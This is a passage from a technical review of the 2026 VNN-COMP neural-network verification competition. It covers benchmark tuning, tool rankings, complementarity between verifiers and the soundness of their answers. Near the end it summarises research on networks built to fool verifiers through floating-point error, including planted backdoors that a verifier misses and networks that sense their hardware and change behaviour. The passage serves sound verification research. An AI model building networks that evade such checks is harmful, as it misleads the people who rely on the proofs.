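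To limit this, the organisers began requiring proposers in 2022 to generate new random instances for the final evaluation. Teams could still tune for small image classifiers, but not for a particular image. The safeguard does not work for some benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, which consists of the original ten properties on the original 45 networks. It has nothing to randomise, and teams have known its 186 instances for years. Judging by their names, 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 dated from 2022 to 2024, so returning teams had plenty of time to find good settings for them.

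The results therefore show what each tool can do when its developers configure it for a familiar type of problem. A newcomer with an unfamiliar network may do much worse. Konstantin Kaulen, who wrote SuperSimple, says he entered such a simple tool partly because the leading verifiers are hard to configure. The proceedings of the 2026 symposium include a paper by him and Holger Hoos on configuring α,β-CROWN automatically.

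In their review of the first three years, Brix and colleagues suggested that proposers could randomise the networks as well as the properties. Teams would then need tools that choose their own settings. In 2026, the organisers still listed reducing tuning among their ideas for future editions.

### Entrants who propose benchmarks

Teams can also propose benchmarks for a competition they enter. At least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came from groups with a tool in the competition. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven, Stony Brook University three, and the groups behind CORA, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple one each.

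Verification researchers are well placed to propose benchmarks because they know which problems are just within reach, and a benchmark is not much use if every tool solves all of it or none of it. But they also tend to choose problems that their own methods can handle. For example, the α,β-CROWN team removed images from its CIFAR-100 benchmark if plain CROWN could verify them. The remaining instances are harder and are the ones where splitting or tighter bounds, α,β-CROWN's strengths, matter most. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved none of the 200 properties.

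The average benchmark scores of the top four tools give some idea of the effect:

| Tool | Seven benchmarks from the α,β-CROWN team | Other 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 92.3 | 96.0 |
| PyRAT | 54.4 | 84.3 |
| NeuralSAT | 50.4 | 80.7 |

PyRAT and NeuralSAT did much worse on the seven benchmarks from the α,β-CROWN team than on the rest, although NeuralSAT's scores on those seven include two zeros, one of them because of penalties. These benchmarks may simply be harder, since they include vision transformers, object detection and SoundnessBench.

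α,β-CROWN did not need them to win. It scored 100 on every one of the other 17 benchmarks and lost points only on three that its own team had proposed. Vibecheck did slightly better than α,β-CROWN on the seven, so α,β-CROWN's whole lead over the second-placed tool came from benchmarks that other people had proposed.

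## What the benchmark results show about each approach

The top two tools in the 2026 regular track both tune linear bounds and split instances on a GPU. PyRAT came third. It also splits instances, but it bounds the outputs with zonotopes. The table lists each tool's place in the last three editions and its 2026 score out of 2,400.

| Tool | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
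| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 7 | 4 | 6 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | – | – | 7 | 1,000.5 |
| n2v | – | – | 8 | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 9 | 665.3 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 | 650.3 |
| nnenum | 4 | 6 | 11 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | – | 7 | 12 | 450.8 |
| Agate | – | – | 13 | 0 |
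| Marabou | 3 | – | – | – |
| NeVer2 | 6 | – | – | – |

Ladner and colleagues conclude that linear bound propagation on a GPU, combined with branch and bound, performs best, as it did in 2025. This describes the winners fairly, but total scores are a poor measure of how well each method proves properties. α,β-CROWN finished 530 points ahead of PyRAT, and 187 of those points came from two benchmarks. On one of them, the binarised traffic-sign networks, tools earned points only for counterexamples. That benchmark also accounts for 39 of the 65 points separating α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck. The comparisons below therefore count proofs separately.

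PyRAT came second in 2024 and third in 2025 on the machine without a GPU. CORA overtook both NNV and nnenum between those two editions, although its team listed the same nine benchmarks and used the same type of machine. According to Brix and colleagues, CORA relied mainly on polynomial zonotopes in 2024. Kaulen and colleagues report that by 2025 it combined zonotopes with input refinement and simultaneous splitting of inputs and neurons. The new method may well explain the rise, but the competition also had more benchmarks in 2025.

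### Networks with few inputs

Zonotopes kept up with tuned linear bounds on all but one of the benchmarks with six inputs or fewer. These are the numbers of properties proved:

| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | CORA | NNV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 139 | 139 | 139 | 137 | 130 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
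| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 8 |
| cGAN | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| cersyve | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| lsnc_relu | 6 | 68 | 68 | 0 | – | – | 0 |

Without the last row, α,β-CROWN proved 232 properties, PyRAT 231 and CORA 220. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT also found all 47 counterexamples on ACAS Xu, so each solved all 186 instances.

PyRAT proved the property slightly faster than α,β-CROWN on each of the first 14 ACAS Xu instances, all of them unsat. It took between 1.1 and 2.1 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took between 1.5 and 2.4. PyRAT was slower at finding counterexamples. On the first six sat instances, it took between 1.0 and 5.8 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took less than half a second each time.

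The choice of bounding method matters little on ACAS Xu, probably because the networks have so few inputs that each split shrinks the error of even a crude bound. SuperSimple, which tunes its slopes but never splits, proved 54 of the 139 true properties. Agate, which splits inputs but uses crude interval bounds, proved 85. nnenum, which uses star sets and splits neurons, proved all 139 on a machine without a GPU. The tools differ in other ways too, so splitting may not explain all of the difference in their results.

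Large networks are not always hard to verify. TLLVerifyBench includes networks with up to 67 million parameters, yet four tools proved all 20 of its true properties. These networks have only two inputs, and their weight matrices are mostly zeros.

The exception, lsnc_relu, comes from control theory. A small network steers a simulated quadrotor drone, and a second network computes a *Lyapunov function* V, a kind of energy that should fall as the system settles. Each instance concerns only the states in a ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂. A box of states usually covers parts of both the ring and its surroundings, so the verifier has to show that every state in the box either lies outside the ring or behaves as required.

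PyRAT found 8 of the 12 counterexamples in lsnc_relu, so it could evaluate the networks. It may have lacked an efficient way to discard states outside the ring, or needed more than the roughly 30 seconds allowed per instance. α,β-CROWN's Clip-and-Verify method discards irrelevant regions, and its developers tested it on Lyapunov functions. They also proposed this benchmark, but Vibecheck solved all 80 instances too, so solving it does not require a feature that only α,β-CROWN has.

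### Image classifiers

On image networks the tools are much further apart, especially when the network is deep:

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 125 | 88 | 104 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 139 | 75 | 100 |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 27 | 22 | 6 | 16 |
| YOLO object detection | 72 | 66 | 64 | 50 | 64 |
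| MetaRoom | 100 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 92 |
| Malware classification | 150 | 121 | 121 | 118 | 120 |

On the first two benchmarks together, PyRAT found 93% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 61% as many properties, so its main weakness is in proving properties rather than finding counterexamples. The networks have 17 to 19 convolutional layers, and small relaxation errors grow from layer to layer. Splitting can't easily reduce these errors, because each image has thousands of inputs and the networks have many unstable neurons.

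MetaRoom also consists of image classifiers, but its networks have only four or six convolutional layers, and the allowed changes correspond to moving a camera by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turning it by less than a thousandth of a degree. Four other tools proved at least 90 of its properties.

(NNV reported 93 proofs on CIFAR-100 and 80 on TinyImageNet, more than PyRAT on both. Some of these may be probabilistic answers from its conformal method, so they are hard to compare.)

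The certified-training benchmark tests networks that should suit verifiers. Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional classifiers with MTL-IBP, a method that uses interval bounds during training to make the network easier to certify. He then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions, and nearly half of those timeouts came from one network. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified images and so gives the highest certified accuracy that a better verifier could find:

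| CIFAR-10 network, ε = 2/255 | Accuracy | Certified | Timeouts | Certified at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |

The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher, but the wider network could still be more robust if it is robust on most of the images that timed out. Researchers who compare training methods by certified accuracy are therefore partly measuring how many images their verifier can finish within the time limit.

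For the competition, Kaulen chose ten instances per network: four that α,β-CROWN had solved within 100 seconds, three that took it longer, and three on which it had timed out. With 360 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck solved 33. No tool overtook α,β-CROWN, although the 18 earlier timeouts gave the others a chance to. PyRAT found 10 of the 11 known counterexamples, one fewer than α,β-CROWN, so it trailed almost entirely because it completed fewer proofs.

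### Large and unusual networks

Parameter counts are also a poor guide to difficulty for larger networks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| nn4sys | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 |
| ml4acopf | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 62 | 60 | 34 | 45 |
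| vit_2023 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 |
| Traffic signs, binarised | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition. It proved only 62% of those for vision transformers with about 1/1,800 as many parameters. Some of the VGGNet16 properties let only one pixel change, so most of the network's neurons stay stable. The time limits differ too: about 20 minutes for each VGGNet16 instance and 100 seconds for each transformer.

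The transformers are harder because every relaxation of attention and softmax adds error. The proposers had also removed the instances that a basic version of CROWN could verify easily. PyRAT has its own abstractions for softmax and proved more of these properties than NeuralSAT. On ml4acopf, which includes sines, cosines and products, NeuralSAT did better than PyRAT. (The table leaves out ACT's 200 reported proofs on the transformers.)

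No tool proved any of the 45 properties of the binarised traffic-sign networks, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, so at most nine could be true. The benchmark therefore offers few chances to test proof methods on sign functions.

nn4sys tests networks that perform jobs inside computer systems, such as predicting where a database stores a record. All 194 of its properties are true. α,β-CROWN proved every one and PyRAT 84%, but CORA has no recorded result and nnenum proved only 22. Some of the networks contain sigmoids, and their input counts range from 1 to 308, so broad support for different networks matters here as well as precision.

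### Comparing several networks

The extended track has two benchmarks with properties that compare runs of ACAS Xu networks, which is a kind of property that version 1.0 of the property format could not express. On *monotonic_acasxu*, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV found all 50 counterexamples and CORA found 47. Every property in that benchmark is false, so the results don't show which tool is best at proving such properties.

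*Isomorphic_acasxu* is more informative. Judging by its name, it asks whether different versions of a network behave alike.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 |

PyRAT may have proved more than Vibecheck because its relational zonotopes keep the error terms that the networks share. Other methods can also work, since α,β-CROWN did better still. If a tool joins both networks into one computation graph, linear bound propagation can substitute the difference between their outputs back to the shared inputs, so that the common terms cancel much as they do in a zonotope.

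PyRAT also proved more properties than Vibecheck over the whole extended track, 83 to 77. It finished behind Vibecheck because it found 101 counterexamples, while Vibecheck found 155. Fifty of those 155 came from one benchmark, *smart_turn_multimodal*, on which only Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN have recorded results.

### What explains the differences

In the regular track, PyRAT proved 396 fewer properties than α,β-CROWN. Of these, 124 belong to the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and certified-training benchmarks, 68 to lsnc_relu and 53 to the vision transformers. The other 151 are spread over ten benchmarks. Zonotopes may not explain the whole gap, because the two tools also differ in how they split, which layers they handle well and how their developers tuned them.

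Bright makes a useful comparison because it uses the same published bounding methods as α,β-CROWN, including tuned slopes and multipliers for splits. Both tools also ran on the same type of GPU machine. These are their proofs on the 11 benchmarks that Bright entered, with three other tools for reference:

| Tool | Proofs | Without safeNLP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,287 | 869 |
| Vibecheck | 1,285 | 867 |
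| NeuralSAT | 1,182 | 792 |
| PyRAT | 1,112 | 725 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 748 |

Excluding safeNLP, α,β-CROWN proved 121 more properties than Bright, and Bright proved 23 more than PyRAT. So two tools with the same core method can differ by more than two tools from different families. α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes and clipping and has had years of engineering, while Bright is still under development. With safeNLP included, PyRAT is ahead of Bright.

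The Relusplitter benchmark comes closer to isolating the effect of unstable neurons. Its proposers take an existing network and rewrite it so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing what the network computes. Suppose, for example, that a ReLU's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The ReLU then returns z, and the network could compute the same value as

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

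Both new ReLUs are unstable. At z = 2 the true value is 2, but the triangle relaxation allows each one any output from 0 to 0.5, so the sum can be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5. A verifier must now split or use a tighter relaxation to recover a fact that was obvious before.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 96 of the true properties in this benchmark, ACT 90, NeuralSAT 84, PyRAT 70 and Bright 58. SuperSimple, which cannot split, proved 28. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks, so these totals do not show how many proofs each tool lost to the rewriting.

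The clearest evidence comes from experiments in earlier sections that changed one part of a tool and kept the rest the same. Better splits in β-CROWN, faster bounds from Scepter and multi-neuron constraints in Marabou all helped, but none of these experiments measured how much each change contributes to the competition ranking.

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight complete verifiers as a user might, with their default settings, whereas developers configure their own tools for the competition. The tests covered 79 image classifiers, with 100 images per classifier and up to an hour per query.

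On the CIFAR-10 ReLU networks, BaDNB, a GPU verifier from the OVAL project, solved 2,332 of 2,500 questions, while α,β-CROWN solved 1,828. However, α,β-CROWN had finished ahead of OVAL in the 2021 competition. Default settings could be one reason for the reversal, although the networks and machines also differed.

Software errors caused much of the apparently weak verification performance in König's study. Each of the five CPU verifiers returned errors other than running out of time or memory on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 questions, mostly because of the network's structure. BaDNB left 1,312 of the 2,500 MNIST questions unsolved, all because of such errors. Neither a longer time limit nor a tighter relaxation would have prevented them.

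König also compared the tools at equal cost. He estimated that a suitable GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much per hour as a small CPU machine, so he cut the GPU tools' time limit by that factor, to about 77 seconds, while the CPU tools kept their full hour. The GPU tools were still the most cost-efficient in many categories, but across the range of perturbation sizes, Marabou solved the most MNIST questions that no other tool could solve. König stresses that the prices are for machines similar but not identical to those in the experiments.

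### How well the tools complement one another

A tool can be useful even if another solves more instances, provided that it solves different ones. König measured this in two ways:

- The *marginal contribution* of a tool is the number of instances that only it can solve. If everyone runs all the tools together, this is how many answers they lose by dropping it.
- The *Shapley value* imagines adding the tools one at a time. It averages, over every possible order, how many new instances the tool solves when it joins.

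Suppose tool A solves questions 1, 2 and 3, and tool B solves 2, 3 and 4. Each has a marginal contribution of 1. Each adds three new answers if it joins first and one if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. Adding an exact copy of A reduces A's marginal contribution to 0, because the copy solves the same questions. A's Shapley value falls only to about 1.17, because A still adds new answers whenever it joins before its copy.

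König's results for the GPU tools on ReLU networks contain a striking case of this:

| Tool | MNIST: solved | Marginal | Shapley | CIFAR-10: solved | Marginal | Shapley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 966 | 1,828 | 7 | 693 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 903 | 1,639 | 20 | 604 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 440 | 2,332 | 250 | 1,066 |

α,β-CROWN solved the most MNIST questions, but at least one of the other two solved each of them as well. König concludes that the leading verifiers strongly complement one another and reports the same for the 2022 competition. There, nnenum and a tool called PeregriNN each solved many fully connected instances that the other missed.

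Within a single dataset, the three GPU tools together solved only 1% to 3% more questions than the best one alone. Over both datasets, they solved 4,672 questions, 15% more than the 4,075 that α,β-CROWN solved alone. Most of that gain came from choosing the right tool for each dataset.

In 2026 there was less room for such gains. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 1,804 instances in ten regular benchmarks. No tool has a marginal contribution on those benchmarks, because every instance would still be solved if any one tool were removed. Over the whole track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances. The other 12 tools combined could therefore add at most 209, an increase of 6.6%, and 77 of those are vision-transformer instances.

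Some tools still find counterexamples that others miss. On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 38, so α,β-CROWN missed at least one. On the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 36, including at least 13 that no other tool found, since Vibecheck and PyRAT together found at most 23.

The tools differ more in speed. On the first ten ACAS Xu instances, ACT was fastest on five, PyRAT on four and nnenum on one. These times evidently exclude startup, because ACT takes 10.9 seconds to start and its times are all below 2.5 seconds. A user with a single instance to check would probably get an answer sooner from nnenum.

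The comparison with König's study is also uncontrolled, because developers tuned their tools for the 2026 benchmarks and tools now combine methods that used to be in separate programs. Someone who runs several verifiers with default settings on an unfamiliar network may still see the larger differences that König found.

### Benchmarks that no longer separate the tools

The top four tools all scored at least 97 out of 100 on the same 8 of the 24 regular benchmarks: ACAS Xu, Collins-RUL-CNN, CORA's own benchmark, the distribution-shift benchmark, LinearizeNN, the malware classifiers, MetaRoom and TLLVerifyBench. These benchmarks barely affect the order at the top, though they still separate weaker tools. Nine tools solved every LinearizeNN instance, even though that benchmark has the largest time budget of any.

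Two of the eight benchmarks hardly require a sophisticated verifier. SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 malware instances, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. On CORA's benchmark it solved 147 of 180, while the best tools solved 152. Within the 30-second limit, each instance in that benchmark seems to be either easy for most tools or, like the remaining 28, impossible for all of them.

The instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved are concentrated in a few places:

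| Benchmark | Unsolved by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- |
| vit_2023 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40 |
| CORA's benchmark | 28 |
| TinyImageNet | 23 |
| Challenging certified training | 22 |
| Traffic signs, binarised | 9 |
| Five other benchmarks | 10 |

All the named benchmarks in this table use image classifiers, and the first five account for 91% of the 209 instances. New image-classifier benchmarks would probably reveal more about the leading tools than another set of small control networks.

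Verifiers that score well in the competition are still far from handling the models that most people mean by AI. A language model with 7 billion parameters has about 92,000 times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. Those transformers classify only 60% and 62% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, because the proposers kept them shallow and narrow to make verification possible. The competition also allows each pixel value in their input images to change by only one brightness step.

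safeNLP is the closest the regular track comes to language. Its instances start from sentences that a language model has already turned into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier checks a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 4,000 parameters. Each input box covers the numbers for one sentence and a sample of its paraphrases, so another paraphrase might fall outside the box. The language model itself is not part of the proof.

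### Which tool to try first

A quick attack and one round of unsplit bounds make a sensible start for any question. SuperSimple does both and needs neither a GPU nor a licence. If it returns "unknown", the 2026 results suggest this order:

| Kind of question | First | Next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to about six inputs, ReLU network | α,β-CROWN or PyRAT | Vibecheck, then NeuralSAT |
| The same, without a GPU | PyRAT | nnenum |
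| Convolutional or residual image classifier | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck, then NeuralSAT |
| Very large network, small change to the input | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck, then PyRAT |
| Transformer | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck, then PyRAT |
| Sines, cosines or products in the network | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck, then NeuralSAT |
| Stability of a controller (Lyapunov function) | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
| Binarised network | α,β-CROWN, for counterexamples | Vibecheck |
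| Property that compares several networks | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT, then Vibecheck |
| All states a controlled system can reach | CORA or NNV | CLIPPER |

VNN-COMP does not test the last kind of question, so that row is based on what the tools compute rather than on their scores. The row for machines without a GPU is based partly on PyRAT's rankings in 2024 and 2025. Marabou is also worth trying for small fully connected networks and larger perturbations, based on König's results.

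α,β-CROWN comes first in most rows, so in practice the choice is mainly about what to run second. A tool with a different way of bounding or splitting is more likely to succeed where α,β-CROWN failed than a close relative such as Bright. NeuralSAT is convenient for an unfamiliar network because its developers designed it to work without tuning. With the other tools, it is worth checking the settings for a similar benchmark in the published competition scripts before giving up.

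If every tool times out, it may still be useful to verify the property on a smaller set of inputs. For robustness, one can halve ε until a verifier finds a proof, then search between that value and the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds. For a network with few inputs, one can split the input box into regions and verify each separately, which at least shows where the property holds and which regions remain unresolved.

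## Checking whether a verifier's answer can be trusted

Anyone can check a sat answer by running the network on the counterexample, but an unsat answer usually comes with nothing to check. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, the tools earned points for 11,178 sat answers and 13,202 unsat answers. The organisers checked all of those sat answers by running the network, but the rules required no evidence for the unsat answers.

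A wrong unsat answer can still be detected if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues' totals imply that the tools found valid counterexamples to at least 1,183 of the 3,373 instances. On most of the others, nobody would notice a false proof. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 484 instances in nn4sys, VGGNet16, YOLO and the vision transformers (vit_2023). A program that printed "unsat" for each of them without reading the files would have scored 100 on all four benchmarks. Its total of 400 points would have put it just behind SobolBox, which scored 450.8.

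Some benchmark proposers try to make unsound verifiers detectable. The α,β-CROWN team kept images with known adversarial inputs, about 18% of the total, in its CIFAR-100 benchmark so that they might expose an unsound tool. It removed nearly all such images from vit_2023 and warns that this benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

### Bugs and misread properties

A verifier is an ordinary program and has ordinary bugs, such as the one that corrupted Agate's counterexamples in 2026.

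A less obvious risk is that a verifier misreads the property file. Even small differences between the teams' readers for VNN-LIB 1.0 can change the answer. The small network's largest output is exactly 2, so no input gives y > 2 and the property y ≤ 2 has no counterexample. A reader that treats ">" as "≥" would accept (1, 0), where y = 2, as a counterexample. Agate's reader did not support strict inequalities when David Shriver submitted it.

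Confusing "or" with "and" could be a more serious mistake. An image is misclassified if any one rival class scores higher than the true class. If the verifier instead searches for an image on which all the rival classes do, it will rarely find one and will often be able to prove that none exists. That proof is correct, but it concerns the wrong property.

If a verifier misreads the VNN-LIB file and answers sat, the organisers can catch the mistake by running the network and checking its output against their own reading of the file. There is no such check for an unsat answer. The shared parsers for VNN-LIB 2.0 should make misreadings rarer. But if many tools use the same parser, a bug in it will cause the same error in all of them, and comparing their answers will no longer reveal it.

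### Rounding errors

Many verifiers reason about networks as if they computed with real numbers, but computers round. The usual 64-bit format keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 1 to 10¹⁷ changes nothing, and the order of a sum matters:

(10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ = 0
(10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 = 1

The true answer is 1. Ordinary networks do not contain numbers this large, and their rounding errors are tiny. But a verifier normally stops as soon as its bound reaches the limit, so a proof may have almost no margin for these errors.

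In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) used floating-point error to defeat a complete verifier on networks they had not tampered with. They looked for images that the verifier only just declared robust, then searched near the decision boundary and found inputs that the network misclassified when run, so the robustness claims were false. They also constructed networks, choosing both the architecture and the weights, for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

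Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, considered a supplier who wants a network to pass verification dishonestly. They built networks whose actual robustness differed radically from what a complete verifier calculated. They could also add a *backdoor* that the verifier did not detect to an existing network, making it misbehave whenever a chosen pattern appeared in the input.

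Suppose part of a network works as a switch, and the running network adds the three terms above in the order that gives 1. If the verifier's solver adds them in the other order, it gets 0 and treats the switch as always off. The proof then omits anything the switch controls. Zombori and colleagues found that a very small random change to the weights defeats their attack, but they expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

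A verifier can account for its own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the interval is certain to contain the true output. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls this *theoretical soundness* and argues that it is not enough, because rounding also changes the output of the deployed network. If the verifier adds the three terms in the order that gives 1, it gets the interval [1, 1], which is correct for real numbers, but a machine that adds them in the other order outputs 0.

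A verifier has *practical soundness* if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce on its actual hardware. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect features of their environment, such as the order and precision of the arithmetic, and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these networks. They also argue that practical soundness takes much more computation, partly because the order of operations can vary between runs.

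PyRAT's claim of floating-point soundness on CPUs is valuable, but it does not guarantee how the network will behave on another machine. For an honestly trained network, a simple precaution is to prove slightly more than necessary, for example that the true class scores at least 0.001 higher than any other, with a margin larger than any plausible rounding error. This offers little protection against a network built to deceive the verifier.

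### Counterexamples close to the limit

Rounding also affects sat answers. Two computers that keep three significant digits can get different results when adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4. The first adds from left to right and gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. The second adds the two small numbers first and gets 101. If this sum is a network's output and the property requires it to be at most 100.5, the same input is a counterexample only on the second computer.

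In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told participants that some inputs in the 2025 competition violated the property on one type of hardware but not on another. The organisers therefore calculated two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one with a small tolerance. The two rankings differed only in the order of the tools in fifth and sixth place, which Kaulen and colleagues identify as NNV and nnenum.

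Earlier editions also applied a tolerance to the input limits, so they could accept counterexamples from outside the region being verified. With the property y ≤ 2, a tool could return x₁ = 1.00001 and x₂ = 0, just outside the square, where y = 2.00002. A tolerance on the inputs would make this a valid counterexample, although another verifier could correctly prove that y never exceeds 2 inside the square.

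In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy its limits exactly. They then ran the network on a CPU with fixed software (version 1.26.0 of ONNX Runtime) and allowed the output to miss its limit by at most 10⁻⁴. For the property y ≤ 2, the rule works like this:

| Input returned | Output y | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1.00001, 0) | 2.00002 | invalid, because x₁ is outside its range |
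| (1, 0) | 2 | accepted within the tolerance |
| (0.9999, 0) | 1.9998 | invalid, because y is more than 10⁻⁴ too low |

A counterexample accepted within the tolerance earns full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise tools that answered unsat, so two contradictory answers can both earn 10 points. Here, the tool that returned (1, 0) would earn points for a wrong answer. But the rule avoids penalising tools for genuine counterexamples whose outputs differ slightly on the reference software.

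Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is itself a finite-precision calculation. Using one fixed software version makes the verdicts reproducible, but a different version could still reach another verdict on a close case.

Rounding at the input limits can also invalidate a counterexample when a tool has found a real violation. Attacks often push inputs to the edge of their range, and many decimal limits have no exact binary form. For example, the 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. If the upper limit is 0.1 and a tool sets an input to this value, the counterexample is invalid under a checker that uses the exact decimal, because the input is out of range by about a billionth.

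### Tests with known answers

Researchers can test a verifier without relying on other verifiers if they know the correct answers to the test problems. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed SAT ReLU, the benchmark built from 3-SAT formulas, for this purpose.

Each network in the benchmark has two outputs, y₁ and y₂. The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, and y₂ is positive unless every input is 0 or 1. The benchmark is hard numerically as well as logically, because a valid counterexample must lie exactly at these limits. An input of 0.01 instead of 0 is not a solution, and if rounding moves an upper bound on y₁ just below 1, the verifier could falsely prove that no counterexample exists.

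α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 instances correctly. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples and proved 39 of the 50 true properties, with no penalties. CORA had one penalty and SuperSimple had 14.

SoundnessBench takes a different approach. Its networks are closer to ordinary classifiers but contain planted counterexamples. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), who introduced the idea in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, train a network with two aims:

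- The network must give the wrong answer at a chosen input inside the allowed box.
- It must give the right answer at the inputs that an attack such as PGD finds.

Training repeats the attack as the network changes and corrects any other counterexamples it finds. The planted counterexample remains, but following the gradient no longer leads to it. A verifier that answers unsat must be wrong, even if no attack can find the counterexample. Zhou and colleagues used the benchmark to find bugs in leading verifiers.

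These are the 2026 results on its 60 instances:

| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | Penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |

Hiding the counterexamples worked against at least a basic attack, since SuperSimple, which searches only with PGD, found none of them. Five tools each proved 14 properties, so the benchmark probably has 14 true properties and 46 false ones. PyRAT, CORA and SuperSimple missed most or all of the counterexamples but received no penalties. When a sound verifier misses a counterexample, it should leave the property undecided rather than claim to have proved it, as these tools did.

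The nine penalties may be for false proofs, faulty counterexamples or a mix of the two. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and its own tool was penalised on it, which at least suggests that the benchmark was not designed to protect that tool.

Passing these tests is good evidence that the parts of a verifier they exercise work correctly. SAT ReLU has only fully connected networks with one hidden layer, and the 2026 version of SoundnessBench has two networks made from standard layers, so neither would reveal a faulty bound for softmax. The organisers judge answers on these benchmarks by the same rules as on other benchmarks, but say they will explore using known answers directly in future.

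### What the 2026 penalties were for

The 2026 report lists 1,135 penalties in the regular track under the heading "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. The heading covers both invalid counterexamples, which may be due only to a formatting error, and proofs of false properties, which mean the tool is unsound.

The results only partly show why a tool was penalised. A penalty on a true property can only mean that the tool answered sat without a valid counterexample, but on a false property the tool may have either done that or answered unsat.

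| Tool | Penalties | Where | What the results show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks | mostly corrupted counterexamples, by its developer's account |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 | at least 58 on false properties |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, three others 4 | unclear |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | unclear |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 | 7 on false properties, 3 invalid counterexamples |
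| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN | both on false properties |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | on a false property |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | probably on a false property |

ACT's three penalties on ACAS Xu are the clearest case. Other tools proved these instances, so ACT must have answered sat. All three are among the last six instances, which cover the properties that the benchmark checks on only one network each. This suggests a misread property more than a rounding error, although the results do not confirm it.

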